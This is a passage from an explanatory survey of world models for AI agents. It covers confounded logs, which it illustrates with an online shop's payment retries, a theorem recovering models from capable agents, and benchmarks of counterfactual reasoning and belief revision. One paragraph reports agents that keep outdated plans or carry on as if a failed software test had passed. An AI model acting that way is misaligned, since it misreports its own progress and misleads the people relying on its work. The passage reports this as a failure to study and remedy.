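VisualWebArena uses copies of websites that researchers can reset, so agents can backtrack there. An agent that searched by backtracking took about 786 seconds per shopping task, against 179 for WebDreamer, which forecasts the results of actions before choosing one. WebDreamer worked best when it forecast only one step ahead. Dreamer-7B is the small model Qwen2-VL-7B after further training on 3.1 million recorded interactions with web pages.

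An ordinary log records only the page that followed the action taken, not the results of the alternatives. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) addresses this by joining logs that pass through the same page and continue with different actions, which gave 7,730 decision points with several recorded results each. In training, the world model describes the result of one action. A second language model, the judge, receives this description and two real pages, one that followed that action and one that followed a different action. The world model earns a reward if the judge picks the right page. The judge sees neither the starting page nor the action, so the description itself has to distinguish the two results.

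On new examples the judge picked correctly 80.8% of the time, compared with 74.5% for WebDreamer's trained model and 70.2% for WebWorld, another recent world model. Guessing would give 50%. Training the same network on the same data to reproduce the whole next page gave only 47.8%. On the tasks of WebArena-Lite, GPT-4o succeeded 13.94% of the time when it acted directly, 21.82% when it chose among five of its own proposals, and 28.48% when it also had the new model's forecasts, so the forecasts added nearly 7 points. The experiment did not include WebDreamer or WebWorld on these tasks, so it is unknown whether the new model's better descriptions would also help an agent complete more tasks than theirs.

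The joined pages match only in their visible content. One visitor may have had a full basket and another an empty one, and they may have clicked differently for that reason. Comparing their records would then mean comparing actions performed in different situations.

### What a model learns from records

In *WebWorld*, Xiao, Tu and colleagues (2026) train their model on about a million recorded browsing sessions by maximum likelihood, which means adjusting the network to make the recorded next pages as probable as possible. If nine in ten records with the same history and action continue with an error page, the best-fitting forecast gives the error page a probability of 0.9. This is the ratio formula applied to counts. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) likewise defines the goal of such models as approximating the conditional distribution of future observations.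 So these forecasts come from conditioning on the present page and the action. Whether they match the forecasts of imaging depends on why the recorded agents acted as they did.

Suppose the staff of an online shop handle each failed card payment by either pressing "retry" or sending an invoice. A second screen shows them whether the bank's system is working, but the records contain only the web page.

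| | Staff press retry | Staff send an invoice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank working | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Bank down | 50 | 450 | 500 |

A retry succeeds exactly when the bank is working. A model trained on these records predicts that a retry will succeed with probability 450 / 500 = 0.9. But an agent that can't see the second screen and retries every payment will succeed only half the time. Imaging that holds the bank's state fixed gives the correct probability, 0.5.

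Suppose a successful retry is worth 10, a failed one is worth −10 because it locks the card, and an invoice is worth 3. The model's forecast gives a retry an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so the agent retries. A retry's true expected utility is 0, so the agent should have sent the invoice. More records of the same staff would only bring the estimate closer to 0.9, and a test on fresh records would confirm that figure. *Do-JEPA* (2026) similarly argues that when hidden causes influence both the recorded actions and the outcome, a model can fit the logs by attributing the outcome to the wrong variable, and its prediction error does not reveal the mistake.

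An agent that knows the causes also needs accurate frequencies. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that if a model is wrong about how often things ordinarily happen, its forecasts about interventions are not guaranteed to be right. For example, an agent that knows a retry's success depends on the bank still needs to know how often the bank is working.

According to *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026), conditioning and intervening agree if the recorded history includes all the information that guided the choice of action. This condition holds in fully instrumented simulators and many tabletop robot experiments. In the shop, recording the second screen would be enough. If some of that information is missing, somebody has to carry out the different actions and see what happens.

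WebWorld's data partly meets this need. In 293,000 of the sessions, a program picked actions at random from those on the page, so no hidden fact about the site could have influenced its choices. In another 94,000, agents pursued set tasks, and Xiao and colleagues kept only the successful attempts. They also removed steps after which the page had not changed. A model trained on these records may overestimate how often clicks work, because the selection in effect conditions on success.

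A different problem arises if the staff *always* press retry on a certain kind of page. The records then fit "a retry leads to payment" and "payment follows whatever you press" equally well. *AnyGoal* (2026) warns that a model trained on one policy's behavior can learn to ignore the action it receives, so it may predict the result of a retry when the planner proposes an invoice. With the ratio formula, the failure would at least be obvious, because the probability of an invoice is zero and the formula is undefined. A network, like a Popper function, still gives a value, but nothing ensures that the value is a good one.

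The agent's own actions can also mislead it. A language model that has just written "retry" conditions on that word when it writes the next line. In the staff's records, a retry was a sign that the bank was working, so the agent may become more confident that the bank is working and not check. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such errors delusions and proposes treating an action as an intervention once the agent has chosen it, which requires a causal model. Ordinary conditioning causes no delusions when no hidden factor influences both actions and observations, as may be the case in many practical tasks.

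### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, approach the question from the other side. They start with an agent that is already good at reaching goals and prove that anyone who can query its choices can recover a model of what its actions do. They make these assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
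- The agent has at least two actions, and the probabilities of their results don't change over time.
- The agent sees the whole state, and its choices involve no randomness.
- For every goal made up of at most n steps, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let p be the true probability that a given action leads from one state to another. The recovered estimate of p is then off by at most

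√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.105 for n = 51 and 0.053 for n = 201. An agent that often fails must still contain an accurate model if it can handle long enough goals.

The proof uses goals that offer a choice between two incompatible results. Suppose pressing a button sometimes turns a light red. We tell a robot that it can succeed by signalling left and then getting at most k red lights in 100 presses, or by signalling right and then getting more than k. Its signal shows which result it treats as more likely. If we raise k from zero and the robot switches from right to left when k is about 30, the probability of red is about 0.3.

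The theorem applies only to goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent cares only about the next state, its choices need not provide any information about these probabilities. The recovered model may also omit a rare event, because the error can be larger than the event's probability. If p is 0.001, the error for n = 51 can be nearly 0.007.

The theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state, so it doesn't cover the shop, where the cause of the trouble is hidden. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible. Even an agent that sees the whole state can reach its goals without knowing which of two parts that change together causes the other. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, or that training on records will produce such an agent. *General Agents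 Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to environments that the agent sees only in part and to agents that choose partly at random, although the model recovered from a randomising agent is less accurate.

### Better forecasts and better choices

If an agent completes more tasks after learning to predict observations, its forecasts may not be the reason. Che, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. They rewarded one version of the model for predicting the true next observation, another for predicting an observation taken from a different step, and a third at random.

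| Rewards | Correct predictions | Success in one attempt | Success in at least one of 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| For the true observation | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| For a wrong observation | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| At random | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

Training on wrong observations made the forecasts much worse, but about nine tenths of the improvement in single attempts remained. Che and colleagues found that all the trained versions compared more candidate actions and repeated themselves less. These changes may explain much of the gain.

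In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let agents in game and robot tasks try an action in an exact copy of the environment before performing it, so the forecasts were accurate. They tested nine models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. Most did worse on average with the copy than without it, except for the GPT-5 family, and some hardly ever used it. The agents had trouble deciding when to simulate and how to interpret the result. In WebDreamer, a fixed program runs the simulations and compares the scores, so the language model doesn't have to decide when to simulate.

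### Tests of intervention and hindsight

A planner that reviews its past choices has to use what it has observed since, as in the firing squad case. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) criticises a common shortcut, in which researchers take a recorded drive, replace the driver's action, and treat the video the model generates as what would have happened. That video is only a forecast, because the model doesn't use the part of the recording that comes after the action.

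*Executable Counterfactuals*, by Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues (2025), tests for this difference with short computer programs. One program takes an input x and draws a hidden whole number r from 2 to 8. If x is at most 15, it returns r − x. If x is greater than 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. Suppose the program returned 23 for x = 20, and the model must say what it would have returned for x = 10 with the same r. Only r = 3 fits the first result, so the answer is 3 − 10 = −7. Working out r from the output is the inference step of Pearl's three-step method for hindsight. The intervention version of the question states r, so the model only has to run the program with the new input.

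The next table gives the percentage of hindsight questions for which each model found exactly the right set of answers.

| Model | Simple conditions | Three hidden numbers | "While" loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 76.2 | 42.3 | 74.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 69.1 | 47.9 | 63.1 |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 60.6 | 58.8 | 46.9 |
| GPT-4o | 25.6 | 41.7 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 20.3 | 37.0 | 9.0 |

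Vashishtha and colleagues report that accuracy dropped by 25 to 40% from intervention to hindsight for strong models such as o4-mini and Claude-4-Sonnet. They also write that reasoning models scored less than half on hindsight, but their table shows this only for programs with three hidden numbers. Most of the models' errors were in the inference step. For example, some assumed a convenient value for r and calculated correctly from there.

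Training a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with rewards for correct answers raised its score on simple conditions from 13.9% to 67.8%, and on "while" loops, which were not in the training set, from 3.3% to 8.1%. Training it to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised its score on simple conditions to 59.0% but lowered its score on "while" loops to 2.1%.

Familiar wording can make a model look better at causal reasoning than it is. *Caliper* (2026) gave five small models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, questions from the causal benchmark CLadder, first in the original words and then with the names of things anonymized. Average accuracy fell from 61.8% to 54.2% on intervention questions and from 56.0% to 53.4% on hindsight questions, and stayed near 51% on questions about plain observation. CLadder's questions have yes-or-no answers, so most of these scores are not far above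 guessing.

The models in both experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores can't be used to judge the systems of late 2026. Newer benchmarks distinguish the same levels. *METER* (2026) uses causal relations described in ordinary text. In *CausalDS* (2026), a data-analysis agent must first decide whether the kind of data it has can determine the effect of an intervention, and abstain if it can't. An agent given the shop's records should abstain, because they do not show how often a forced retry would succeed.

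### Tests of belief revision

Researchers have also tested whether language models revise their conclusions when they should. *Belief Revision* (2024) introduced Belief-R, which tests whether a model correctly keeps or drops an earlier conclusion when given new evidence. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) cites a later benchmark, ReviseQA (2025), which tests revision over several turns of logical reasoning. Both benchmarks test how models respond to learning new information, so a good score on either would not show that a model can forecast the consequences of an action it has only supposed.

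Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Agent-Editing World Model* that agents searching the web or writing software may keep outdated plans despite contrary feedback, or treat unsupported assumptions as facts. An agent that reads that its program failed a test but carries on as if it had passed violates even AGM's success postulate. Sun and colleagues doubt that predicting observations is the best remedy, since the agent can get real ones by acting. Their model evaluates each proposed action before the agent performs it and rewrites the reasoning behind unproductive ones. Across six benchmarks, this raised average scores by 3.2 to 6.7 points over the best alternative they tried.

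A limited search found no study that compares imaging with AGM revision in language-model agents. The book and the magazine would make a good first test, with different objects in case the puzzle was in the model's training data. In one prompt, somebody has seen the book on the floor, and in the other, a robot has orders to put it there. Each prompt would include a starting probability of 0.7 that the book is on the table, and the model would estimate how likely the magazine is to be on the table afterwards. The model would be using the right rule for each prompt if it answered "certain" to the first, as AGM revision and conditioning require, and 0.3 to the second, as imaging requires. To distinguish AGM revision from conditioning, a further prompt would have to contradict something the model had accepted as certain, because the ratio formula is then undefined.
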